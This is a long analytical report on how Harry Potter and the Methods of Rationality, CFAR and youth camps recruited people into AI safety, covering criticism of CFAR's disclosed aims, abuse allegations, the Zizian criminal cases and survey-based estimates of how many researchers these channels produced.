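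Much of the aim that CFAR was accused of hiding was public. Yudkowsky had announced in 2009 that he wanted to produce rationalists and recruit some of them, and Hoffman blogged about CFAR's second purpose in 2013. Regular readers of LessWrong would almost certainly have known about the connection with AI, but the $100 donor or a programmer who found the workshops through CFAR's website could easily have missed it. The charge is therefore wrong if it means that CFAR had a secret plan, but fair as a complaint about what CFAR left out when it addressed newcomers.

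Salamon has largely accepted this complaint. In a later LessWrong discussion, she called CFAR's public statements "deceptive, in a fairly common but nevertheless bad way". She said the founders had conflicting hopes for the organisation and wrote their appeals to avoid disappointing anyone who shared any of them. They asked what would sound good and be true, rather than what they were ready to commit to. She also saw problems in having helped MIRI, and taken money from donors worried about AI, while teaching hobbyists who weren't necessarily looking for that.

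One of the early organisers, apparently Salamon again, admitted in the same discussion that some organisers had drawn guests into ways of finding meaning that made them "easier to influence and control", although she wouldn't have put it that way at the time. She also thought the organisers had sincerely tried to improve people's thinking and had often succeeded.

A former colleague who had spoken for CFAR in public disagreed with Salamon about the deception. The colleague had tried unusually hard to be honest, and doubted that Salamon's description fitted the others or even most of what Salamon herself had written. Someone who worked there from 2017 to 2021 recalled that CFAR had repeatedly tried and mostly failed to settle its priorities, and that a number of the staff really did want to improve people's reasoning in general. By this account, CFAR had several agendas and published a description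 of its aims vague enough to cover all of them. This is more forgivable than deliberate deception, but participants still couldn't tell what a particular instructor wanted from them.

A similar charge concerns teenagers. A LessWrong member recalled a Twitter thread by Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist, about a camp for olympiad students, presumably SPARC. As the member remembered it, Yuan said the camp promised to help students achieve their potential but was really trying to manipulate them into AI safety research. Muehlhauser's 2012 post had made the hope of recruiting such students public, though few parents would have seen it.

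### The Bloomberg investigation

In March 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek (2023) published an investigation by Ellen Huet into abuse and other harm among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. It opens with Sonia Joseph, who loved HPMOR at 14 and later moved to the Bay Area to work in AI. At 22, she had dinner with a startup founder of about 40 who was said to be close to the investor Peter Thiel. According to Joseph, he boasted that Yudkowsky had modelled one of HPMOR's professors on him, defended sexual relationships between adults and children, followed her home and insisted on staying the night. She later dated an AI researcher, whom she accuses of sexual misconduct and reported to the San Francisco police. She says people in the community questioned her mental health to discredit her. She moved to Canada, where she continues to work on AI.

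Eight women told Huet that harassment and abuse were common in the community, and five women accused men in it of sexual assault or misconduct. One said she lost job offers and speaking invitations after she confronted a prominent AI researcher, and that others told her such allegations harmed the progress of AI safety. These are allegations, not court findings. But if people did respond this way, their concern for AI safety gave them a reason to protect an accused man that most social circles don't have.

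The LessWrong post *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* quoted the article at length and predicted that the forum would respond with "minimization and denial". Several commenters said that the community had already dealt with most of the cases. They said that two of the stories seemed to be about the same man, and that the article hadn't mentioned that several rationalist groups had banned him. Another commenter replied that LessWrong had advertised an online talk by this man in 2020 and nobody had objected. A woman who works on AI alignment said she had never experienced anything like what the article described and thought it extremely biased. Another AI researcher, who read the forum for its research on interpretability, said she had been abused in these communities, found the replies horrifying and no longer wanted to come to the site. She is one of the few people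 on record who already did relevant work and were driven away.

Others argued that there was no good evidence of more abuse than elsewhere. One commenter's arithmetic shows why average behaviour by men wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose 1% of men harass women. A group of 1,000 people that is 10% women has 9 harassers and 100 women, while an evenly mixed group has 5 harassers and 500 women:

9 ÷ 100 = 0.09 harassers per woman

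5 ÷ 500 = 0.01 harassers per woman

Each woman in the first group faces nine times the risk, although the men in it behave no worse. The first group's share of women matches the share in LessWrong's 2012 survey.

The best documented case concerns Brent Dill, who moved into a rationalist house in Berkeley in 2014. In a 2019 account of its mistakes, CFAR said it believed that he had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two of his partners. This was CFAR's own conclusion, not a verdict. Dill had attended two CFAR workshops and been a volunteer or contractor at three other events, including the ESPR camp in 2017. There he invited a student, who was a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, and he persuaded a CFAR staff member to ask the camp director's permission. By the time other staff stepped in, the student had decided not to go. The student does not believe they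 were harmed.

In January 2018 a former partner took allegations of abuse against Dill to a panel that CFAR had set up to decide who could attend its events. In April the panel advised against banning him, and CFAR's leaders agreed. The panel's report left out the nature of the allegations for privacy reasons. The panel later circulated a summary, quoted by Huet, which said Dill was aligned with CFAR's goals and "should be seen as an ally". In September, after three people published accounts online, CFAR provisionally banned him, disbanded the panel and apologised.

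CFAR later said it knew of no serious harm resulting from Dill's involvement in its events. But it would not have been surprised to learn of some, because many people had told it that they met him at an event or trusted him more after seeing him at one. In *Brent Dill*, a pseudonymous defence, Defender (2026) maintains that the public story is wrong but concedes that nobody who knows the full story wants to vouch for it publicly.

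### Life around MIRI

A CFAR workshop in January 2015 helped Jessica Taylor choose MIRI over Google. In 2021 she described what followed in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She found the research great fun at first. Around 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect powerful AI much sooner, and the work became secretive. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other about their projects. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because discussing it might make AI arrive sooner.

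In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break, during which she believed she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She had taken psychedelic drugs to try to fix several psychological problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, then two weeks in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months. She thought it unsurprising that, after being told for a year that a blog post might help to end the world, she came to fear her own thoughts. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate circle who had been hospitalized for psychiatric care.

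Taylor was careful about blame, since several of the people affected had never worked for MIRI or CFAR, and she thought many ordinary companies also damage their employees' mental health. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that her troubles came largely from the influence of Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI. In *Occupational Infohazards*, she answered that readers had wrongly taken his comment to discredit her account. Her former employer at MIRI believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. A colleague who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI said their experience had been very different, though that didn't make hers false.

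The counterfactual test applies to harm as well as to recruitment. If CFAR gets credit for a share of Taylor's research because its workshop helped bring her to MIRI, it should also take the same share of the blame for any harm the job did her. Nobody can now measure how much of her illness came from the job, the drugs, her friends or her own vulnerability.

### The group around Ziz LaSota

Ziz LaSota was at the centre of a small group that broke with the community around CFAR because they thought it was corrupt. Outsiders call them Zizians. Some of them had attended CFAR events. In 2019, LaSota and several others came to a CFAR event in masks to hand out pamphlets attacking MIRI and CFAR, and police arrested them. Taylor links two suicides to the group, and thinks that it attracted people who were already prone to extreme guilt and that it did not try to relieve their guilt.

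Investigators have linked the Zizians to six deaths since 2022. According to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), seven members were in jail in three states that February, all awaiting trial. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported a new murder charge in June.

| Deaths | People charged | Latest reported stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind in California, 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack | Trial postponed several times; Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty (February) |
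| Rita and Richard Zajko in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle Zajko, with murder | Charged in June; she denies any involvement |
| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder, with killing him | Awaiting trial (February) |
| David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member, in a shootout in Vermont, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, with Maland's murder | Pleaded not guilty; no trial date (June) |

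The US Department of Justice is seeking the death penalty against Youngblut. VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to Border Patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) reports that it is still unclear what she was doing in Vermont. LaSota, whom the authorities call the leader, faces trespassing, gun and drug charges in Maryland and a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, but no murder charge against her has been reported. Her lawyers say she rejects the name Zizian and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Fenton (2026) reported in November that LaSota would represent herself in the federal case, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

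Blaming the killings on a reasoning workshop would be a mistake, even if prosecutors prove every charge. The group had rejected CFAR three years before the first death, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Zajko and LaSota met online. Ball (2025) writes in *The end is nigh* that HPMOR inspired both LaSota and Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm central to the FTX collapse, but he doesn't explain how the novel affected what either of them did. Almost all of the book's many thousands of other readers never joined a violent group or took part in a fraud.

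The community may still bear some responsibility. It brought together young people who took ideas very seriously, told them that the future of the world might depend on a few of them, and encouraged them to change how their minds worked. Yuan, who dropped out of a mathematics PhD after he came to believe AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, told Huet that this belief can be used to make people do "all sorts of crazy stuff". Most people who hold it never hurt anyone, but an organisation that recruits by appealing to such high stakes should expect a few recruits to react badly. CFAR admitted in 2019 that until recently it had spent little time vetting its guests and volunteers.

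### People who went to build AI

Yudkowsky's warnings also attracted people who wanted to build the AI he warned about. Ball reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start the company. Altman has also said that Yudkowsky has "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). According to Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman avidly read Yudkowsky's work as a young man, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was an early follower of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Yudkowsky also introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Thiel, who became their first major investor.

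Altman's remarks are the strongest of this evidence because he was describing his own company, but he may have been teasing. He has also suggested that Yudkowsky deserves the Nobel Peace Prize. At most, his remarks show the influence he attributed to Yudkowsky. OpenAI might well have started without Yudkowsky, since rapid progress in machine learning was attracting money and talent anyway, and DeepMind might have found another investor within months.

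HPMOR, CFAR and SPARC seem to have played little part in the best-known cases. The introduction to Thiel came before CFAR existed, and the founders were apparently impressed by Yudkowsky's argument that machines could become enormously powerful. That argument, part of the direct case about AI, could persuade a reader that AGI was possible and important without persuading them that it was too dangerous to build. Teaching people to reason before presenting that case was supposed to reduce this problem, but nobody has shown that it did. Neither CFAR nor SPARC has published how many of its alumni work on making models more capable.

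Some people influenced by rationalist ideas have worked both at AI developers and on AI safety. Engage Dharma's *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), a repost of a press article, names Paul Christiano, along with Legg and Amodei, as influenced by these ideas. Christiano worked at OpenAI and then led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Whether the builders outweigh the safety researchers depends mainly on how much sooner the builders cause dangerous AI to arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky's writing and the three channels added 100 safety researchers who each work for ten years, or 1,000 researcher-years. If his influence also brought dangerous AI forward by a year, a field that kept its 2025 size of roughly 1,100 jobs would lose 1,100 researcher-years of preparation, slightly more than it had gained. The loss would equal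 the gain if dangerous AI arrived about eleven months sooner.

The sum gives every researcher equal weight and leaves out the possibility that faster progress itself drew people and money into safety work, as ChatGPT did. It also leaves out who runs the companies. A supporter of Christiano's 2017 argument would say it is better if the people who control AI at least worry about it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this defence, writing in their 2025 book that the developers' plans for keeping AI safe don't sound like the plans of engineers who respect the problem.

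## 2020 to 2026: how many researchers the channels produced

The figure of 100 safety researchers, weighed against the people who went to build AI, was made up for the calculation. Nobody has counted the real number. The closest thing to a count is a pair of long surveys that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran in 2020 and 2023 to learn what had brought people into the kinds of work it funds. Open Philanthropy also paid for much of CFAR's and SPARC's work.

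### The 2020 survey

The people in the 2020 survey were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to protect humanity's long-run future. That includes AI safety, but also preventing engineered pandemics and recruiting more people to such causes. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited 242 people they knew whose careers seemed especially likely to do good, preferring those who had come to their attention since mid-2017. Of those invited, 217 answered, although the questionnaire took about three hours. Each respondent could take $200 or send the money to a charity.

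*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021) reports that 39% of the 217 respondents had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Some did technical AI research, and others worked on AI policy or biosecurity. Many were young and had not yet settled on what to work on. The survey's percentages are therefore only a rough guide to the percentages among AI safety researchers.

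Open Philanthropy measured influence in four ways:

- Top factors: respondents wrote down whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with similar people, and chose up to four. They could name anything, including a parent.
- Mentions: this was the share of respondents who brought something up anywhere in those open answers.
- Impact points: respondents rated 34 organisations, authors and meeting places. "Slightly helped" scored 1, "helped" scored 3 and "helped a lot" scored 10. Hindering scored the same with a minus sign.
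- Top influences: respondents chose the three items on the list of 34 that had helped them most.

Suppose one respondent ticks "helped a lot" for CFAR, and both "slightly helped" and "hindered" for LessWrong. CFAR gets 10 points, and LessWrong gets the average of 1 and −3, which is −1. The scale makes one large change worth ten small ones, which is a judgement call. Open Philanthropy also gave more weight to people whose careers it thought most valuable. That raised OpenAI's scores, because its employees had high weights and credited their employer, but most other results changed only moderately.

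Seven influences did well on nearly every measure: Yudkowsky's writings, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, Bostrom's institute, Bostrom's writings and Peter Singer's writings. A second group, made up of CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI, did as well on some measures and worse on others. LessWrong was listed separately, so Yudkowsky's score doesn't include the forum he started. His score covers both the Sequences and his other writing, so it doesn't isolate HPMOR's influence.

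When a respondent named the summer fellows programme or AIRCS, Open Philanthropy split the credit equally between CFAR and MIRI, as Salamon had recommended. Even with its share of that credit, fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed CFAR among their top factors. CFAR still ranked fourth among everything people named, because the answers were so varied. Respondents gave 867 top factors, and about half had nothing to do with effective altruism or related communities.

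The highest-scoring of the 34 efforts got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought a few might turn out to be more than a hundred times as influential as the rest. The scores count against any claim that one book or workshop built the field, but they are not adjusted for size or cost. A camp with 30 students a year could do a great deal for each of them and still score far below 80,000 Hours.

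The answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. Among 50 respondents whose answers it checked closely, about a fifth named one organisation, work or forum as a top factor but preferred a different one when they saw the list. A list can remind people of things they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to answer an easier question, such as whether they like an organisation.

### What the survey missed

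Rose says most of the effects in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018. Jessica Taylor and Scott Garrabrant had joined MIRI by the end of 2015, so people like them were unlikely to qualify as recent. Readers who found HPMOR in 2010 and had entered the field by 2014 were also unlikely to qualify. The survey probably undercounts the effects of HPMOR's first readers and CFAR's first workshops, when the field was small and each new person mattered most.

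The survey also covers mostly successes. Someone who disliked a CFAR workshop and never thought about AI again would not have received an invitation to respond. Ten of the 34 influences had some connection with rationalism, and respondents more often felt negative about these or thought they had done harm, with some exceptions. For all but a few influences, negative points were less than 10% of the total, but the respondents were people who had stayed involved. Open Philanthropy published only the ten best scores on each measure, because it worried that publishing low scores would damage organisations more than the evidence justified.

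Advisers suggested respondents, and some of these advisers worked at organisations on the list, which may have helped those organisations. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and many respondents could expect to apply to Open Philanthropy for money one day, so they had some reason to be polite about groups it funded.

### First contact and age

Open Philanthropy also sorted respondents by how they had first come across effective altruism, rationalism or Bostrom's arguments about existential risk, with a separate category for HPMOR. If a friend mentioned the novel in passing and the respondent then read it all and moved on to LessWrong, Open Philanthropy credited HPMOR. It credited the friend instead if the friend had done most of the explaining. This rule is sensible, since almost anyone could have recommended the book.

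Personal contact was the most common route among respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey, at roughly a quarter. It was also the most common in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, at 16.3%, ahead of 80,000 Hours at 12.8%. That survey was open to anybody in effective altruism, and its respondents were somewhat less likely than Open Philanthropy's to have come through HPMOR or LessWrong. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of its own users, 4% had first learned about effective altruism through LessWrong. These surveys included people outside AI safety, but it would still be surprising if HPMOR had been the first contact for more than about one in ten people in the field, and 3% is quite possible. Both figures are well below the 22% of LessWrong survey respondents in 2012 who said the novel had brought them there.

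The median respondent first heard of these ideas at 20, and 27% had heard of them by 18. SPARC and ESPR take teenagers, so they could have been the first contact for at most about a quarter of respondents. Most of that quarter must have first heard of them some other way, since the two camps together have had fewer than a thousand pupils.

Open Philanthropy asked respondents what the best age to hear about the ideas would have been. The average answer was about 16, but this is imprecise because Open Philanthropy recorded "in high school" as 16. Several people wished they had known before they chose a university subject, and only five said they would rather have heard later. These answers favor reaching teenagers, but they come only from people who stayed in the field, and people who love their work often wish they had found it sooner. A student who heard about AI risk at 15, became miserable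 and dropped the subject would give a different answer, but the survey did not include such people.

### The 2023 survey

In 2023 the foundation ran a similar survey of 329 people, including people early in their careers and staff at AI companies and research and policy organisations. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) reports how many put each influence in their top four without seeing a list. Bergal works on the foundation's "capacity-building" team, its term for bringing people into the field and training them.

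| Influence | People naming it, out of 329 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |

Yudkowsky had 37 mentions, the most of any writer, followed by the philosopher Will MacAskill with 17. HPMOR has no row of its own, so readers who credited the novel are presumably counted under Yudkowsky.

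CFAR and SPARC don't appear in Bergal's table. Its smallest number is five, so each was probably in the top four for fewer than five people. CFAR's result is much worse than in 2020, but the 2023 answers mainly concern the years 2020 to 2022. AIRCS stopped in 2020, and CFAR held few other workshops after that, so the result mostly confirms that CFAR had stopped recruiting. It is more disappointing for SPARC, which kept running, though a student who attended in 2021 would still have been at university in 2023.

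ESPR's seven mentions are impressive for a camp whose family of programmes has had almost 400 alumni. They equal almost 2% of that number, while CFAR's mentions in 2020 equal about 1% of its 1,317 alumni even if it got the maximum of 15. The comparison is crude because the two surveys reached different people, and some of the seven may have taught at the camp. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, told Bergal that he and the colleague who later brought him into that job met while teaching at the Atlas Fellowship. That would count as a success for Atlas as a place to meet people, but not for its teaching of teenagers.

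Bergal warns that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that recruit people, and that a question from a funder may have made respondents think of projects the funder had supported. About 60% named at least one of these projects in their top four. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* relies on the same result to argue that the field would not have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment. Both organisations are therefore using a single piece of evidence, and both recruit people or pay for recruitment.

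### Researchers' own accounts

By his own account, Neel Nanda encountered two of the channels. He read HPMOR at 14 and through it found LessWrong and effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, which gave him ideas about ambition and clear thinking and some friends in the community. ESPR now lists him as an instructor.

He told Bergal that he was still fairly sure he would go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague". At Cambridge he spent time with the effective altruism group. In his second year, a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could learn about AI safety without committing his life to it, and put him in touch with people working in the field. After graduating in 2020, he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on three AI safety internships, one of which he now calls "kind of useless" in terms of impact. He then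 took a job at Anthropic, where he discovered that he was very good at interpretability.

Nanda is clearly a first-contact recruit of HPMOR, and he names both the novel and the camp among his main influences. It is much harder to judge what he would have done otherwise. Without HPMOR he might never have gone to ESPR, but he would probably still have gone to Cambridge, where the group was active. If he had read HPMOR and attended ESPR but not had the call, he might be a trader. At least four influences (HPMOR, ESPR, the Cambridge group and the call) may each have been necessary, so a count of the researchers produced by any one of them could include him in full.

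Ryan Kidd also read HPMOR and LessWrong at school, but they did not make him expect powerful AI soon. He became a climate activist, then modelled nuclear winter during a physics PhD. He turned to AI only after he rediscovered it through effective altruism around 2020 and read Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. He now directs the training organisation MATS, so he is a borderline case under a definition that requires research. He ranks HPMOR fourth among his influences, behind his university group, Ord's book and a 2022 workshop on AI risk. HPMOR gave him the idea of "heroic responsibility", which in the novel means being responsible for how things turn out, not just for doing your own part.

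Kidd may have begun his career in AI safety nearly a decade after reading the book, and several other things happened in between. A survey in 2015 would have missed him, and one today might overstate the novel's influence on him because he now works among people who also love it.

Bergal publishes nine such accounts. The other seven don't mention HPMOR or CFAR, and none of the nine mentions SPARC. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation company Apollo Research, started with a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that someone gave him in his first week at university in 2015. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, had known since he was young that superintelligence would be frightening, but thought it was far off until he joined a student group at Harvard. Bergal picked people who had entered the field in about the last five years and says the selection isn't representative. An equivalent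 set from 2015 would probably have included more people who credited CFAR, such as Taylor and Garrabrant.

### A range for each channel

A rough estimate has to start from the size of the field, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts at 400 full-time posts in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. One researcher objected that these figures count staff at AI safety organisations and leave out many people in universities who do the same work under another name. The field is therefore probably larger, and if the channels' shares of it stay the same, they produced more researchers than these figures imply.

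If HPMOR was the first contact for 3% to 10% of 1,100 people, it introduced 30 to 110 of them. The 11% who named Yudkowsky's writing as an influence would be about 120 people. If HPMOR accounts for a fifth to a half of those, it influenced about 25 to 60 people.

CFAR is almost the reverse, in that people credit it with more influence but few first heard of AI safety there, since the alumni it profiled for AI safety work already knew the subject. Its 2017 count suggests 15 to 20 researchers, with 28 more alumni working toward joining the field. AIRCS then reached perhaps 200 people, and a tenth of them might have entered the field and credited the workshop. If most of the 28 also became researchers, the total would be close to 70.

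The figures for the camps are the least reliable. They rest on seven mentions of ESPR in 2023, the survey's incomplete coverage, and the likelihood that some researchers attended SPARC but have never said so publicly.

Each figure in the counterfactual column is the stated-influence figure multiplied by between 0.1 and 0.3, roughly the difference LaVictoire and Taylor thought CFAR had made to their own chances of working at MIRI.

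| Channel | First contact | Stated influence | Would not be in the field without it | Stated influence as a share of the field in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | 30–110 | 25–60 | 3–18 | 2–5% |
| CFAR, including AIRCS and the summer fellows | 0–15 | 20–70 | 2–21 | 2–6% |
| SPARC and ESPR | 5–20 | 5–25 | 1–8 | 0.5–2% |

The rows can't be added together because they overlap. Nanda, for example, belongs in two of them. The CFAR row also combines indirect recruitment with programmes that were openly about AI. Nearly half of the technical researchers CFAR profiled found those programmes the most influential, so the ordinary workshops may deserve credit for only about half of the researchers in that row.

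These shares were higher when the field was smaller. Garrabrant, Taylor and LaVictoire, who all joined MIRI in 2015, would have been a tenth of the 30 or so researchers then. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits a growth rate of 21% a year to technical positions. At that rate, 300 positions in 2022 implies about 115 in 2017, and CFAR's 15 to 20 researchers would have held roughly one in seven of them. The share could be a little lower, because some of those researchers may have done policy work. The field has since grown mainly through other routes.

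### How many years of research this added

A count of people who would never have joined leaves out everyone who joined sooner. The gain from both groups is

researcher-years gained = N × (q × L + (1 − q) × d)

Here N is the number of researchers who came through the channel, and q is the share of them who would never have entered the field without it. L is the length of a career in the field, and d is how many years sooner the rest entered because of the channel.

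For CFAR in mid-2017, N = 15 is the low end of the count. Suppose that a fifth would never have come, that a career lasts 15 years and that the others came two years early:

15 × (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2) = 15 × 4.6 = 69 researcher-years

Three people who would otherwise never have joined account for 45 of these years, and twelve who joined earlier than they would have account for the other 24. The total is most sensitive to q, as the table shows for the same 15 people and career length.

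| Share who would never have come (q) | Half a year sooner | 2 years sooner | 5 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 30 | 75 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 40 | 83 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 69 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 116 | 128 | 150 |

People's own estimates of d vary a lot. Garrabrant's was half a year, and Soares's was at least a couple of years. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants in AI governance and came to the field through the Oxford effective altruism group, told Bergal that the group may have led her to take AI safety seriously about six months earlier than she otherwise would have. AI safety was already well known at Oxford when she came across it. A reader of HPMOR in 2011 could have gained much more time.

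The release of ChatGPT makes q and d hard to separate. In 2016 it was reasonable to say that half of CFAR's recruits would never have found the field alone, and that the others joined two years early. But many of them would surely have noticed AI by 2023, after ChatGPT came out. So perhaps only a fifth would never have joined, while the others joined seven years early. The gain is 128 researcher-years under the first set of assumptions and 129 under the second. The effect may therefore be large even if all the recruits would have joined eventually.

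Careers may also be shorter than assumed. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that about half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at AI research. If recruits get only six useful years each, the first sum falls from 69 to 42. Anyone who started in 2015 has already worked for eleven years, so shorter careers would lower the estimated value of late recruits much more than that of early ones. The formula also counts every year of work equally, but a year in 2015, when there were 30 researchers and hardly any established methods, may have been worth several in 2026.

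It leaves out the work that recruits gave up. Nanda might have earned a trader's salary and donated much of it. A CFAR guest who left biosecurity for AI would be a loss to biosecurity.

### Scott Alexander's claim

Scott Alexander claimed a much larger effect than these figures suggest in his September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that HPMOR "one-shotted a substantial percent of the world's smartest STEM undergrads", meaning that it won them over in one go, and he put its value to Yudkowsky at a few billion dollars. Fifteen years earlier, when hardly anyone else was working full-time on AI safety, Alexander and others had gently suggested that fan fiction might not be the best use of Yudkowsky's time.

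As evidence, Alexander says he still meets young MIT students who work on AI safety. When he asks them in public how they got into it, they mention their adviser, but later, in private, they admit it was HPMOR. If this is common, surveys undercount HPMOR's influence, especially when respondents give their names to a funder. But students who seek out Alexander probably read his blog, and researchers who read it are much more likely than others to have read HPMOR.

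In the 2020 survey, about 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, nearly as many as at Oxford, which has almost three times as many undergraduates. Yet MIT's effective altruism group influenced respondents much less than Oxford's did, so something else was bringing MIT students in. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a plausible explanation, but so are LessWrong, friends in the same dormitory, and the large number of MIT students who are taught to program.

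The first part of Alexander's claim can't be literally true of careers. If 5,000 students a year count as the world's smartest in science and mathematics, there were about 75,000 in the fifteen years after HPMOR began. Even 5% of them would be 3,750 people, more than three times the number of jobs in the whole field. The claim could be true of students who loved the book, since it has plausibly had hundreds of thousands of readers by now and Samin's olympiad winners rated it very highly.

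Whether the estimate of "a few billion" dollars, taken here as $3 billion, is plausible depends on what counts as a recruit. If HPMOR gets full credit for 110 first-contact recruits who each work for 15 years, it produced 1,650 researcher-years, and each would have to be worth $1.8 million. Alexander could defend that figure, given the salaries he had in mind. If the count includes only the 40 people who say the novel was important, and without it a fifth of them would never have entered the field and the rest would have entered two years later, the gain is 184 researcher-years. Each would then have to be worth about $16 million.

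HPMOR could have produced far fewer than 184 researcher-years and still been an excellent use of Yudkowsky's time. He wrote it over five years while also doing other work, so 184 researcher-years would be more than thirty for each year he spent. If it only led 25 people to join the field six months earlier than they otherwise would have, it still added 12.5 researcher-years, or 2.5 for each of his. It is less clear whether the novel contributed more than his own research would have in that time, because he was one of about a dozen people in the field when he started, and some of his recruits began with useless internships.

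## 2020 to 2026: recruiting directly, and how the results compare

The pandemic stopped CFAR's workshops in 2020. When its regular workshops returned in late 2025, CFAR no longer wanted them to recruit for AI safety. By then the field had training programmes that named AI safety on the application form. MIRI, for which CFAR had done much of its recruiting, had turned to warning the public about AI.

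### CFAR after 2020

CFAR called its first months without workshops a sabbatical. According to *How is it going with CFAR*, the staff read, planned and considered online workshops or mentoring by video. CFAR resumed workshops in autumn 2022 with four in the Czech Republic, which were free to guests, but CFAR (2025) describes the whole period up to mid-2025 as quiet.

The new workshops of November 2025 and January 2026 were as long as the old ones and took about two thirds of their content from them. The rest covers subjects such as pride in craftsmanship and where people find the energy for hard work. CFAR used to charge $3,900 and now charges most guests between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on income. Although all its instructors work very part-time, the November workshop lost about $28,400. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon says that CFAR no longer plans its work around recruiting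 people to AI safety, and that she would rather close it than go back to doing so.

Salamon joined the field in 2008, when she estimates that about twenty people worked on it, for the combined hours of five full-time workers. She was frightened about AI all the time. She tried to put this aside at workshops, but the guests she most wanted to invite back were those who might do AI safety research, give money or organise other alumni. She was too tired to take much interest in people who just knew how to make things she didn't know how to make. CFAR also had a financial reason to focus on AI safety. She says a large majority of its donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected CFAR to help in some other way. The December 2016 announcement therefore partly brought CFAR's public aim into line with what its donors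 were already paying for.

Salamon (2022), in *Comment reply*, had already explained how recruiting affected what CFAR taught. Her main example is an exercise called internal double crux. Someone who accepts the argument for AI risk, but doesn't really expect anything to happen, spends about 90 minutes holding a conversation between these two positions until they reach a view that both sides accept. Salamon developed it partly by thinking about how mathematicians read a textbook. They check that a proof is valid, then keep asking why the result has to be true until they can see it. But the exercise became prominent at AIRCS and the summer fellows programme largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously.

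She now suspects that it often helped the more articulate side to win, even when that side was wrong. A man she calls Bob had burned out while working on AI safety. After they did the exercise together, he was no longer very worried about burning out and went back to the work. He burned out badly again a year or so later.

This is close to what the lawyer feared in 2016, that instructors committed to AI risk would keep the exercises that supported their view. Salamon calls her account guesswork, and she wrote it without consulting most of her former colleagues. It still deserves much weight, because she was describing her own choices and had little to gain from making them look bad.

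Her colleagues had different motives and remember CFAR differently. Leah, who taught there for a year, says some people worked at CFAR because they thought it was the best thing they could do about existential risk. That wasn't her reason, and she told people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain". Duncan Sabien, who worked there until 2019, is much more critical. Commenting on CFAR's announcement of its new workshops, he wrote that some staff had agendas, often unstated, which could come before a guest's interests. He said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending. He thought more than 95% of guests had no such problem, and he gave no details about the others. Salamon rejects the charge and says she generally told guests when recruiting for AI safety was relevant to her dealings with them.

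Another commenter, who had really enjoyed CFAR ten years earlier, wrote that it "finally got me to take action". They started studying how to make AI more capable, which they now think was a bad result. A workshop that helps people act on their goals doesn't determine what those goals are, and many able programmers wanted to build AI.

### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI stopped recruiting for its own reasons. In 2020 and 2021 it put many of its people on an ambitious research project that produced essentially nothing, and it ended the programmes that AIRCS had been recruiting for. More recently, it has had a team working on the technical side of AI governance and has made a large effort to reach the public.

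The plainest case is the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which states its conclusion in the title. They argue that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent machine with anything like today's methods, it will kill everybody on Earth, so the world has to stop the attempt. In 2009, by contrast, Yudkowsky kept the subject off LessWrong for its first weeks because he thought it would take over the forum.

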